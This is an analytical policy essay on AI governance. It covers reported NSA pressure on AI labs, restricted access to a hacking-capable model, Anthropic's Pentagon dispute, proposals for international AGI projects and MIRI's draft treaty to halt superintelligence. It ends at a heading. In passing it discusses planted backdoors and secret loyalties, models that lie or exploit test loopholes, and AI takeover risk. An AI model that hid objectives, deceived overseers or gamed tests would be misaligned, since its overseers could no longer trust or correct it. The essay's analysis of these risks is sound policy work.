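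The NSA had reportedly tried to control the research as well as the announcement. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, summarizes a New York Times story based on unnamed sources. According to that story, the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic weeks earlier to pause their cryptography work and leave any further research to a small team that coordinated with the agency. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, compared the agency's efforts to "a secret regulatory regime". The agency disputed this account and said it was not slowing AI, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI after reports it asked labs*.

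If the reports are right, this was the least accountable of the three decisions. A company can legally turn down a request, but both companies knew what had happened to Anthropic in February. Nobody has to acknowledge such a request, so no judge reviews it. The NSA also has mixed motives, because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. If only the NSA and two companies understand a weakness, the agency could use it for spying even though it endangers the public.

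### Would a pause have helped?

Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, opposed slowing the research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, Goldwasser (2026) argues that testing cryptography strengthens it. She wants careful disclosure but doubts that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The joint statement cites her essay to support its point that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same things.

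The announcement supports her. Two companies found weaknesses independently within a few months, so a third could probably do so before long. Researchers also need to test the methods that everyone is supposed to adopt. Several of the main post-quantum methods rely on mathematical structures called lattices, and Anthropic's AI had recently found a new theoretical attack on lattice problems. The companies say this attack is unrelated to the weaknesses they announced in December. If the laboratories stopped testing, the world might spend years moving to methods that the best AI could break.

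The case for a pause requires only that delay give people time to switch, even if the weaknesses don't stay secret forever. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to move their own systems by the middle of 2027. American and British authorities had set a target of the start of 2031, according to ABC News' *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). If a foreign laboratory needed seven months from December to make the same discoveries, roughly the lag of the best open-weight model, it would have them in July 2027. The two companies would have switched just in time, but anyone who waited for the official target would be exposed for another three and a half years.

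A pause in two American companies would not close that gap, because it would delay the foreign laboratory only if that laboratory depended on American results. A pause might keep a stronger attack from leaking in the meantime, and there is a good case for working on such attacks in small, closely guarded teams. But switching faster to new encryption methods would do more. Even that would not protect everything, since the NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later.

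### Who should get dangerous capabilities

The proposal to make companies sell every model they use internally would have given the public wide access to a model like Mythos. A rural hospital could then have looked for flaws in its systems as early as JPMorgan Chase did. Everyone would have seen how good AI had become at hacking, and no company would have decided whose systems stayed vulnerable. It would also have prevented anyone planning a coup from benefiting from exclusive access.

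Releasing the model in April would have given it to criminals too. Defenders have to repair every important flaw, because an attacker needs only one that they missed. With thousands of flaws still on Anthropic's list in November, immediate release would probably have helped attackers more. Anthropic was therefore right to hold the model back at first, but the case for doing so weakens every month. Once attackers have a comparable model, restrictions mainly keep the tool from defenders. A company that restricts access should therefore say when the restriction will end, or what would end it, and give those it excludes a way to appeal.

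Secrecy about the methods of attack is easier to justify for the cryptographic weaknesses, because they take longer to repair. But people will replace their encryption only if they know they are in danger, so they at least need a warning. The companies and the government released one without naming the encryption methods at risk. A large bank can respond by replacing everything, but a small organization that can afford to replace only one system this year doesn't know which one to choose.

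Narrow access also concentrates power in the few people who have it. A government that could secretly read encrypted messages might use that ability against opposition politicians or journalists as well as foreign spies. Telling fewer people about the ability makes a leak less likely but abuse easier to hide. One remedy is to include people with different loyalties, such as opposition legislators and independent cryptographers, even if they must keep the details secret.

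### A company's right to refuse

The government's case against Anthropic's limits rests on democracy, since voters can remove a president and Congress can change surveillance law, but the public cannot vote out a company's managers. Managers who refuse to help with mass surveillance might later refuse to help defend an ally they dislike. Michael told the court that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If officers had to do that during an attack, an Anthropic executive would be taking part in a military decision. But Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage limits.

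The fear that Claude might contain "hidden biases or backdoors" is also more reasonable than it may look, because the experiments with hidden objectives showed that auditors who see only a model's answers can miss what its developer has planted. But this is true of every supplier's AI, so it is a reason to inspect them all rather than single out the supplier that argued about its contract.

Anthropic's best argument is that once AI replaces the analysts and soldiers who could have refused an order, someone else must be able to refuse, and the company that makes the AI is one candidate. Mass surveillance and autonomous killing are also among the most useful things AI could do for a ruler who wants to govern without consent. A contract that allows every lawful use offers little protection if the ruler's own officials decide what is lawful. Anthropic was open about its limits on use, and the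 government was free to buy from another company.

The limits were a weak safeguard, however. Anthropic could not see whether the military obeyed them, and within hours of the break OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon. For the same reasons, the limits hardly amounted to the "veto power" that Hegseth said Anthropic wanted. The government used far more power in response, trying to stop thousands of private companies from dealing with a firm that had declined one contract. Anthropic survived and went public nine months later at a very high valuation, but a smaller company facing the same threat might have given in.

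Congress could settle much of this by writing limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons that bind every agency and supplier. Neither Amodei nor Hegseth would then decide alone, and no company would lose business by being the only one to refuse. But an American law would do little for people elsewhere. Software with the flaws that Mythos found runs on computers around the world, and foreign banks and hospitals also depend on the cryptography whose weaknesses two American companies now know. Foreign governments had no vote on who could use Mythos or what the companies would disclose.

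## A single international AI project

If the most dangerous AI work took place in a single project governed jointly by many countries, foreign governments would have a say in such decisions. Giving the project a monopoly on that work would also end the race between its members. The United States proposed a similar arrangement for atomic energy in 1946, and the plan's failure still influences the AI proposals.

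### The Baruch Plan

In early 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. The State Department asked a group of experts, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, how the world could control them. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes their answer, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. The experts assumed that inspections would not be enough, so they wanted a United Nations authority to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. The authority would spread its plants across many countries so that no single country would end up with all of them if the arrangement collapsed.

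The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission on June 14, in a speech that Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946) reproduces. The authority would own or manage all atomic activities that could threaten world security, and license and inspect the rest. Only the authority could research atomic explosives, because Baruch thought it had to know more than anyone else to recognize misuse. Its monopoly would also simplify inspection, because inspectors who found someone else's dangerous plant would not need to work out what the owner intended.

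Baruch wanted "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for violations. He proposed to remove, in atomic cases, the veto that each of the five great powers held over action by the UN Security Council. He warned that a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, which left little time for debate. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working.

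Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, punish violators under their own laws, and keep the veto. This would have disarmed the United States before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. In December ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice ended it. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

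The United States and the Soviet Union never found an order of steps that both considered safe. Baruch wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet uranium, which would have taught the Americans a great deal before they gave anything up. They could then have walked away. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to Soviet leaders like a threat to the Soviet state's survival. Many American officials also preferred to keep the bomb because they expected their monopoly to last for years. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan.

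Baruch's attack on the veto got much of the attention. Delegates privately called it "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, thought the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war whether or not it had a veto. An AI project would face the same problem, since voting rules restrain a powerful member only as long as it is willing to lose a vote. A member that seized a finished AI model could also use it at once, rather than waiting a year as it would for a bomb.

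### A monopoly on advanced AI

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose that a single institution develop all advanced AI. MAGIC would be the only body in the world permitted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work that people can.

Member countries would order cloud companies to block any training run outside the project that exceeded a compute limit, for which Hausenloy and colleagues suggested 10²⁴ FLOP. Members would check on one another and refuse to sell advanced chips to countries that stayed out. They would also have to keep lowering the limit as algorithms improved. At the sixfold yearly rate of improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated, a single H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed would by October 2026 need only 67 days to train a model that had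 taken 10²⁴ FLOP three years earlier. At a threefold rate, it would need about a year and a half. The same arithmetic applies to whatever level of capability members want to contain, even if they decide that this particular model is harmless. To keep its monopoly, the project may eventually have to monitor individual computers as well as large data centers.

MAGIC would start with models about as capable as existing ones and try to prove them safe before building anything stronger. If it failed, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Its computers would not be connected to the internet, and the site would be in a neutral place, perhaps Singapore. Researchers would see only their own part of the work, accept monitoring of their private lives and risk prison if they revealed secrets. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that this could stifle research, and suggest a network of fewer than ten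 laboratories as an alternative.

Any country could join, but only vetted researchers would work on the most dangerous systems. The first products would be narrow scientific tools, such as those for finding new medicines, because MAGIC could share the discoveries with every member at almost no cost. If general-purpose AI later proved safe, members would divide the money it earned.

*Taking control* (2023), a policy paper by Hausenloy and colleagues that makes the same proposal, promises "democratic oversight", with world leaders and AI experts deciding what is safe to develop. But it does not explain how members would vote. This is a serious gap, because the secrecy that keeps spies out would also help an insider plant a secret loyalty in the model. The insider's colleagues would see too little to notice it, a whistleblower could go to prison, and no rival laboratory would have the expertise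 to examine the model.

### The satellite model

Intelsat, an organization with its own voting rules, is a precedent for an international AI project. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, describes how the United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964 to own a worldwide network of communications satellites. The United States could have built one alone, but it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War.

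Members' votes depended on their use of international telephone lines. This gave the United States 60.1% at first, and the rules guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%. But for fourteen kinds of important decision, it needed another 12.5% from its partners. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. If there was no agreement after sixty days, the requirement for budgets, contracts and some other matters dropped to 8.5%, so the United States and those three countries could pass them without European support.

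Intelsat's members set it up in only two years, partly because they agreed on temporary rules and left the hardest questions for later. They made most decisions unanimously, and the network covered the world by 1969. The permanent rules, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40%. The United States had expected its influence to decline along with its technological lead. An intelligence explosion could instead widen the leading country's lead, giving it less reason to promise to give up power later or to keep that promise.

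Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a draft treaty based on Intelsat. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, because these countries already share intelligence or supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan would not be a founder, to make it easier for China to join later. Other countries and large companies could buy shares. The project would hire one or more AI companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence, and members would need its permission for any training run above 10²⁷ FLOP.

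A country that stayed out but observed this limit would still get cheap access to some of the project's AI, the right to trade in AI products, a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty, and a share of the profits. A country that ignored the limit would lose all AI-related trade.

If the project earned a profit of $1 trillion, the United States would receive $520 billion and the other eight founders a combined $150 billion. Countries in good standing would share $100 billion, half divided equally among them and half according to population. If every country qualified, the half based on population would come to about $6 a person, compared with about $1,500 per American from the US share. The United States would also have paid for 52% of the project, and cheap access to AI might be worth much more to a poor country than the cash. Still, a promise to share benefits guarantees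 little until a treaty specifies the amounts.

### Counting the votes

Votes in this project would depend on shares. The United States would hold 52%, the other founders 15%, countries in good standing 10%, and buyers the remaining 23%. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes. These include the AI's goals, model releases, penalties for violations and changes to the treaty.

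If countries held all the shares, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points of the vote to pass a major decision. The other founders could supply 15, about a third of a point more than needed. If those founders held equal shares and even one refused, the United States would need votes from elsewhere. China could not block the decision alone even if it bought every share for sale, because it would have about 24% of the votes and blocking requires more than a third.

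Companies may buy shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23% for sale, only 77 of every 100 shares would carry votes. The United States would have 52 of those 77, or 67.5%, and could make every major decision alone. It would also have this power at the start, before anyone had bought those shares.

| Who holds the 23 shares for sale | US share of votes | Extra votes the US needs for two thirds | Could all other countries together block it? |
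|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 52% | 14.7 of the other 48 | Yes |
| Half countries, half companies | 58.8% | 7 of the other 36.5 | Yes |
| Companies, or nobody yet | 67.5% | None | No |

The two-thirds threshold in the table applies only to shares that carry votes. In the bottom row, the Americans would still need 14.7 votes from other countries if the treaty instead required two thirds of all shares.

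Forethought's main proposal avoids this problem by also requiring the consent of two thirds of the founders. The United States would need the support of at least five of the other eight founders. Any four founders could block a major decision, even though four of the smaller ones might together hold only 7.5% of the shares. But the draft treaty in the appendix omits this condition, so a member that reached two thirds of the votes could rewrite the rules and make its control permanent.

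Forethought's proposal adds physical and technical safeguards to its voting rules. Half the data centers would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut the computers down. If the technology allows it, the project would also encrypt each model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that six of the nine would have to cooperate to unlock them. This would protect a stored model better than one in use, because a computer usually has to decrypt a model to run it. It is also difficult to decide how many governments must agree to use the switches. If one government can use them alone, it can threaten to shut down the whole project to get its way, but if all must agree, a country that seizes the project can keep it running by refusing.

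The allies would have some bargaining power. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that chip manufacturers cannot currently replace, and the Netherlands could threaten to withhold them. That threat is most useful before the project begins, since chips already installed in American data centers would keep working.

### A Manhattan Project for AI

The United States could also centralize AI development without its allies. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for advanced AI (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). MeriTalk reported that this was the commission's top recommendation and that the recommendation called for long-term contracts and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for resources. The commission offered no specific investment strategy, according to Tong (*US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style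 AI initiative*).

Supporters often cite spying. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) asserts that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI laboratory, and argues that the government must help protect them. Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, also favor a large national effort, but think the Apollo program is a better model than the Manhattan Project because it drew on the whole of society.

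Two years after the recommendation, private companies still build America's leading models. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) has a chapter on China's attempt to control the AI supply chain, but none on an American AGI project. Calls for state control continue, some for reasons other than competition with China. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) argues for taking the technology away from "oligarchs".

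A national project would be easier to set up than an international one, but it would do less to limit the power of a head of government. Gibbons warns against leaving enormous decisions to one person, citing the American president's power to order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent. She applies the warning to the heads of AI companies, but it applies even more strongly to a president who controls both the armed forces and the country's only advanced AI project.

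### Two ways to lose the future

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn mostly useful inventions and some dangerous ones, but it might draw a black ball, an invention that by default destroys the civilization that makes it. He imagines a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Deterrence between governments would not help there, since one murderous person in a million would be enough to destroy cities.

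Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological progress will eventually make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and solving problems that require every country to cooperate. If many people could cause mass destruction, preventing it might require constant surveillance of nearly everyone. He accepts that such powers could help a tyrant, and offers the hypothesis as only one consideration in favor of creating them.

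The economist Bryan Caplan is more worried about tyranny. His essay *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) argues that totalitarian regimes have tended to soften when their leaders died and less committed successors took over, and that people living under them could also see that freer countries were richer. A world government would have no freer neighbors, and better surveillance and longer lives could help its rulers avoid succession problems. Caplan guessed there was a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within a thousand years and last at least another thousand. He lowered this to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25% if only one remained.

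These numbers are guesses, but the gap between 0.1% and 25% shows how much Caplan's estimate depends on there being more than one country. A joint AI project would not abolish any countries, and its members would keep their armies, courts and elections. A project that only inspected data centers would be far weaker than the government he fears. But one that owned the world's only superintelligence might be able to overpower its members. Forethought has discussed whether the first developer of AGI could become a world government in practice.

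Bostrom and Caplan could both be right. If anyone can use a technology to destroy cities, that technology needs global control, but global control of everything else could be permanent tyranny. Superintelligence is a difficult case because controlling it might bring control of everything else.

### One Western project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Hadshar and Tom Davidson, compares a single project with several competing ones. A single project would reduce the pressure on Western companies to neglect safety. However, regulation could also relieve some of that pressure, and competition sometimes encourages companies to look safer than their rivals.

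A single project's effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Combining the West's chips could lengthen the American lead, which would give researchers more time to slow down when AI became dangerous. But China might respond by combining its own projects, and bureaucracy might slow the Western one. The effect on security is also uncertain. Spies would have fewer places to attack and the government would defend them better, but there would be more to steal, so attackers would try harder.

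It is clearer that a single project would concentrate power. Nobody outside it would have the same expertise, so insiders could more easily hide misconduct. It would not have to sell its best AI to stay ahead of competitors, so the public would have less access to that AI. The project would probably also work more closely with the White House. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that centralizing would probably do more harm than good because of these dangers, but they are very uncertain and advise against confidence in either direction.

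Their conclusion depends partly on their estimate that the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a single project would cut the risk of an AI takeover by a fifth but raise the risk of permanent rule by a few people by five percentage points, and that both outcomes would be equally bad. If the risk of AI takeover is 10%, the project removes two percentage points of risk and adds five, so it makes things worse. If the risk is 90%, close to what MIRI's leaders expect, the project removes 18 points and is clearly worth having. It breaks even at 25%. People who agree about everything else could therefore disagree about centralization because they disagree about the risk from misalignment.

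MacAskill, writing for the same organization in 2026, tentatively favored an international project. His view conflicts less with Hadshar and Davidson's than it seems to, because he was considering a project in which other democracies could restrain the United States, whereas they were mostly considering one tied closely to the American government. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) says that its researchers do not currently plan to take most of this work further. MacAskill published a detailed plan partly because a sudden change in politics might leave little time to write one. Politics changed that quickly after Hiroshima, when Baruch's radical idea became official American policy within a year.

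### Checks against capture

The most useful voting rule would be Forethought's requirement that founders consent as countries, regardless of their shares. The treaty should include it and protect it from amendment by weighted vote. Other members also need protection, since six founders could still agree to exploit everyone else. Decisions about who receives the benefits could require the consent of countries outside the founding group.

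Limiting the project's role would also make it less dangerous. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that it could train the basic models and test their safety, then let several private companies adapt the models and sell access. The rules could forbid the project from buying media companies, running advertisements or lobbying politicians. These limits would leave it with fewer ways to turn its AI into political power, while competition between sellers would keep prices down.

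They also suggest requiring a leading project to sell other developers any model trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. Effective compute combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the algorithms. This rule would work better during an intelligence explosion than a limit measured in months, because it would keep the gap near tenfold however fast algorithms improved. Like a company's duty to sell its models, it would also spread dangerous abilities.

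Safeguards against secret loyalties would need inspection teams from several countries. Each team should have access to the weights and training data, report to its own legislature as well as its government, and be free to hire people from outside the project. MAGIC would have to make exceptions to its strict secrecy for these teams. Having several teams is worth the extra risk of leaks, because anyone who captured the project could also capture a single inspectorate.

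Hadshar and Davidson have not seen a plan that they consider nearly strong enough, and ask what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring its checks. Wallace's criticism of Baruch suggests part of the answer, which is that a check is stronger if it still works after a member decides to break the treaty. Dividing the model weights and data centers among countries meets this test better than a vote does, and the planners of 1946 wanted to spread atomic plants around the world for the same reason. Even so, a country that holds part of the project might use AI to seize or rebuild the rest.

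Forethought's draft would let members delay permanent arrangements until five years after AGI is developed or until 2045, whichever comes first. By then, one member might no longer need the others' consent. Members should agree on the permanent limits before the project builds anything that could put one of them in that position, even if this slows the treaty negotiations.

Both AI proposals also depend on stopping everyone else from building frontier models without permission. If countries could enforce that ban, they might not need a central project to build superintelligence. They could extend the ban to themselves, and no institution would own the technology that makes capture dangerous. They would give up or at least postpone its benefits, and they would still need inspectors with considerable power.

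## A treaty to halt superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025), contains a draft treaty that would ban superintelligence, including for the countries enforcing the ban. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that stops everyone from building it, possibly for decades.

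The idea is older than the draft. In 2023 MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, called for a moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a data center that broke it, as MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) recounts. The same year, another draft, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation, proposed a worldwide cap on training compute. By 2026 calls for a ban had reached the US Congress.

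### The case for stopping

The draft starts from the claim, made in Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. Scher and colleagues do not try to prove this, but they give reasons to expect alignment to be hard. Because training does not specify a model's goals, nobody can be sure how the model will act in a new situation. Developers have not solved easier problems either, since users can still trick models into giving answers that developers tried to block, and some models lie or exploit loopholes in their tests. If a superintelligence went wrong, people might be unable to correct it.

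Scher and colleagues argue that even a much lower estimate of the danger would justify a halt. In a 2023 survey, 38% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at everything. No government would license a nuclear plant with that level of risk. But a 10% risk does not by itself justify this particular treaty, which has dangers of its own and might fail.

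Some AI companies hope that AI will solve alignment for them. Scher and colleagues warn that early systems may not be good enough to do so, and that better ones may not be trustworthy. The warning is fair, but a halt would leave alignment researchers with weaker AI to help them.

### What the treaty would forbid

The treaty defines superintelligence more narrowly than usual, as AI so superhuman that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Because nobody could safely test for that ability, the treaty presumes that anyone who exceeds its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

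| Amount of training | What the treaty requires |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | Nothing |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer shows its code and data in advance, uses only approved methods and gets written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP in total | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

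Some models of the time had already exceeded the upper limit. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, had taken about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. People could keep using the 50 to 100 models that had passed the limit by mid-2025, partly because many were publicly available to download and no government could recall the copies.

An Executive Council would run the coalition, at first with the United States and China as its only members. It would decide by consensus. A technical body would track chips, approve training methods and test new models, and either country could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the head of that body could change the limits at once, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

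Other countries could join, and members could normally buy AI chips while outsiders could not. The treaty has to cover everyone because a narrower halt would not last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but ignored everyone else, they would gain perhaps a couple of years. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could accept inspections without formally joining, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

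### Finding and watching the chips

Software is harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, so the treaty focuses on hardware. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a registered facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a well-funded university laboratory might own that many. Owners would still own their chips, but some would have to move them to a monitored site and use them remotely.

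On the draft's figures, an unregistered cluster of 16 chips would need a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the main limit of 10²⁴. However, it could reach the 10²³ limit on further training in only 73 days, and the models that people can download and train further are much better now than when Scher and colleagues wrote the draft.

Inspectors would start with the largest clusters. An appendix schedules clusters of more than 10,000 H100s for the first day, more than 1,000 for the tenth and more than 100 for the hundredth, and leaves two years for the rest. The treaty allows only 120 days for all of them, which the appendix suggests is unrealistic. Ten thousand H100s use 7 megawatts, not counting cooling, so satellites and electricity records can help find them. Inspectors would also visit aluminum smelters, where large power connections could disguise a data center. Smuggled chips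 would be harder to trace, and Scher and colleagues think China may have between 100,000 and a million smuggled H100s.

New chips are easier to track, because most depend on TSMC's factories and ASML's machines, and two or three companies dominate the memory they need. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to a registered data center.

Inspectors would then have to check what the chips are doing. Chips must exchange data much faster to train a model than to answer users' questions, so inspectors could slow the connections between chips enough to prevent a large training run while still allowing a chatbot to operate. They could also measure power use and rerun samples of the work that operators declare. Chips that can reliably report how they are being used might take two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site, and operators would have to switch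 off any chips whose use inspectors could not verify.

This part of the draft is out of date. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing AI could not do much to help build superintelligence, so inspectors could mostly ignore how people used it. By autumn 2026, METR's study of Anthropic suggested that AI was already speeding up such work. Inspectors would now have to tell whether the existing models in a data center were being used to serve customers or to develop better training methods. Scher and colleagues said it was unclear how hard this would be, and warned that it would get harder the longer governments waited.

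### Why a compute cap erodes

If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, then after two years a fixed compute cap would allow models that need 6 × 6 = 36 times as much compute today. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would then be as capable as one trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP today. As of 2025, only about 30 models had used more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and GPT-4 was the first.

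The clusters that inspectors have to watch shrink at the same rate. Suppose they want to cover any cluster that can do what 16 chips can do when the treaty starts:

| Time since the treaty began | What the cap buys, at threefold progress | What the cap buys, at sixfold progress | Smallest cluster to watch, in H100s, at threefold progress | Smallest cluster to watch, in H100s, at sixfold progress |
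|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 16 | 16 |
| 1 year | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 2 years | 9 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 3 years | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ | 0.6 | 0.07 |

An H100 is three to ten times as powerful as most home computers. At the sixfold rate, inspectors would need to monitor ordinary home computers within two to three years. Scher and colleagues use an older threefold estimate, which would give inspectors until about the fourth year.

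The cap has already begun to weaken. At sixfold annual progress, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP in December 2026 would match one that took about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than DeepSeek's R1 used, in November 2025, when Scher and colleagues published the draft. The cap was chosen to stay below the better models of 2025, but it would now permit some that surpass them.

Progress might slow under the treaty even without a ban on research, because developers discover many improvements through large experiments that they could no longer run. But progress can come in jumps that give inspectors little warning. By one estimate, the transformer alone, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

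### The cost of restricting research

To keep the cap effective, the draft treaty would restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, on spreading training across many small clusters, and on designing and making better AI chips. The technical body would allow some of this research under supervision and ban the rest. Members could not fund, publish or teach banned research. Work on particular applications, such as finding new drugs, would remain legal. If AI improved anyway, tests of newly trained models should detect the improvement, and the technical body could lower the limits.

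Enforcement looks feasible because few people do this work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments would interview them, track where they work and place auditors in organizations that might be hiding banned research. Governments could also pay researchers to do other work. After the Soviet Union collapsed, an international center gave former Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills.

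The closest American precedent for secrecy is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even outside government. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine from explaining the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the law violated free speech. A ban on publishing better training algorithms would raise the same question in a field with far more commercial and academic uses.

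The restrictions would also block improvements unrelated to superintelligence. A more efficient training method could let a poor country build its own medical chatbot and use less electricity, but it would also weaken the cap. Safety research would suffer too, because researchers who better understand how models learn can often see how to make them learn faster. Officials would have to decide which findings a doctoral student could publish. The draft lets researchers request changes to the rules but gives them no independent court of appeal.

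Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but defend it as the lesser evil, because without it governments would eventually have to monitor home computers or accept that the compute cap no longer worked. The table supports their argument. A lasting cap requires either controls on research or surveillance that becomes more intrusive every year.

### Inspections, force and the end of the halt

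Governments would use their own spies and satellites to look for violations, and the technical body would share everything it learned with the American and Chinese governments. Members would have to protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. If someone produced credible evidence of a secret site, the council could order a short-notice inspection of it, known as a challenge inspection. The host country would have to let the inspectors in within 24 hours. No country would face more than twenty such inspections a year.

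The council must approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. A veto would look suspicious and might cause the treaty to collapse, but it would also give a cheating country valuable time. The draft takes the Chemical Weapons Convention as its model, but the convention's rule is much better, since a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it.

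Members would normally begin with sanctions against violators and outsiders but could, as a last resort, sabotage, seize or bomb AI hardware. A government that did this would have to explain publicly what it had attacked and why, and stop when the danger was over. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

A member could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to give up its large chip clusters and chipmaking machines or make them unusable. After leaving, it could still face attack if it tried to build superintelligence.

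The halt has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that it might end once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success, experts agree that their methods would work on superintelligence, and governments can prevent misuse and theft. A single project under worldwide monitoring could then proceed carefully. Leaders might also demand solutions to unemployment and concentrated power first. But none of these conditions is in the treaty's articles, which let the council change the rules whenever its members agree. The United States and China could end the halt too early, or either could prolong it indefinitely by refusing to agree.

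### The record of arms control

Countries that distrusted each other have accepted intrusive inspections before. Under START I, the 1991 treaty that limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons, inspectors made hundreds of site visits in the first few years. Under a 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, inspectors could watch the gates of former missile factories for thirteen years and weigh or sometimes X-ray departing vehicles. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared 97 production facilities, and inspectors have confirmed that most of them were destroyed. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

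Scher and colleagues point out that such precedents show an arrangement is possible, not that it would work for AI. The failures are just as relevant. India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons without joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left the treaty and built them despite sanctions. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, and then ran a vast secret weapons program. The Soviet case is the closest to AI research, because laboratories are much easier to hide than missile bases.

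Nuclear treaties could also survive some failures. The world has lived with North Korea's bomb for twenty years, but by the draft's reasoning it might not survive a single superintelligence. Physics limits how little uranium or plutonium a bomb can use, whereas the compute needed for a given level of AI capability keeps falling. Thieves have to carry stolen uranium across a border, but they can copy a stolen model around the world in minutes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, while under this treaty, the two leaders in AI would have to stop first.

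AI is easier to control than nuclear weapons in one respect, because many countries mine uranium but almost nobody can make advanced AI chips. This advantage won't last if China builds its own chip supply chain, which is a good reason to register chips soon, whether or not governments ever agree to a halt.

### Deterrence by sabotage

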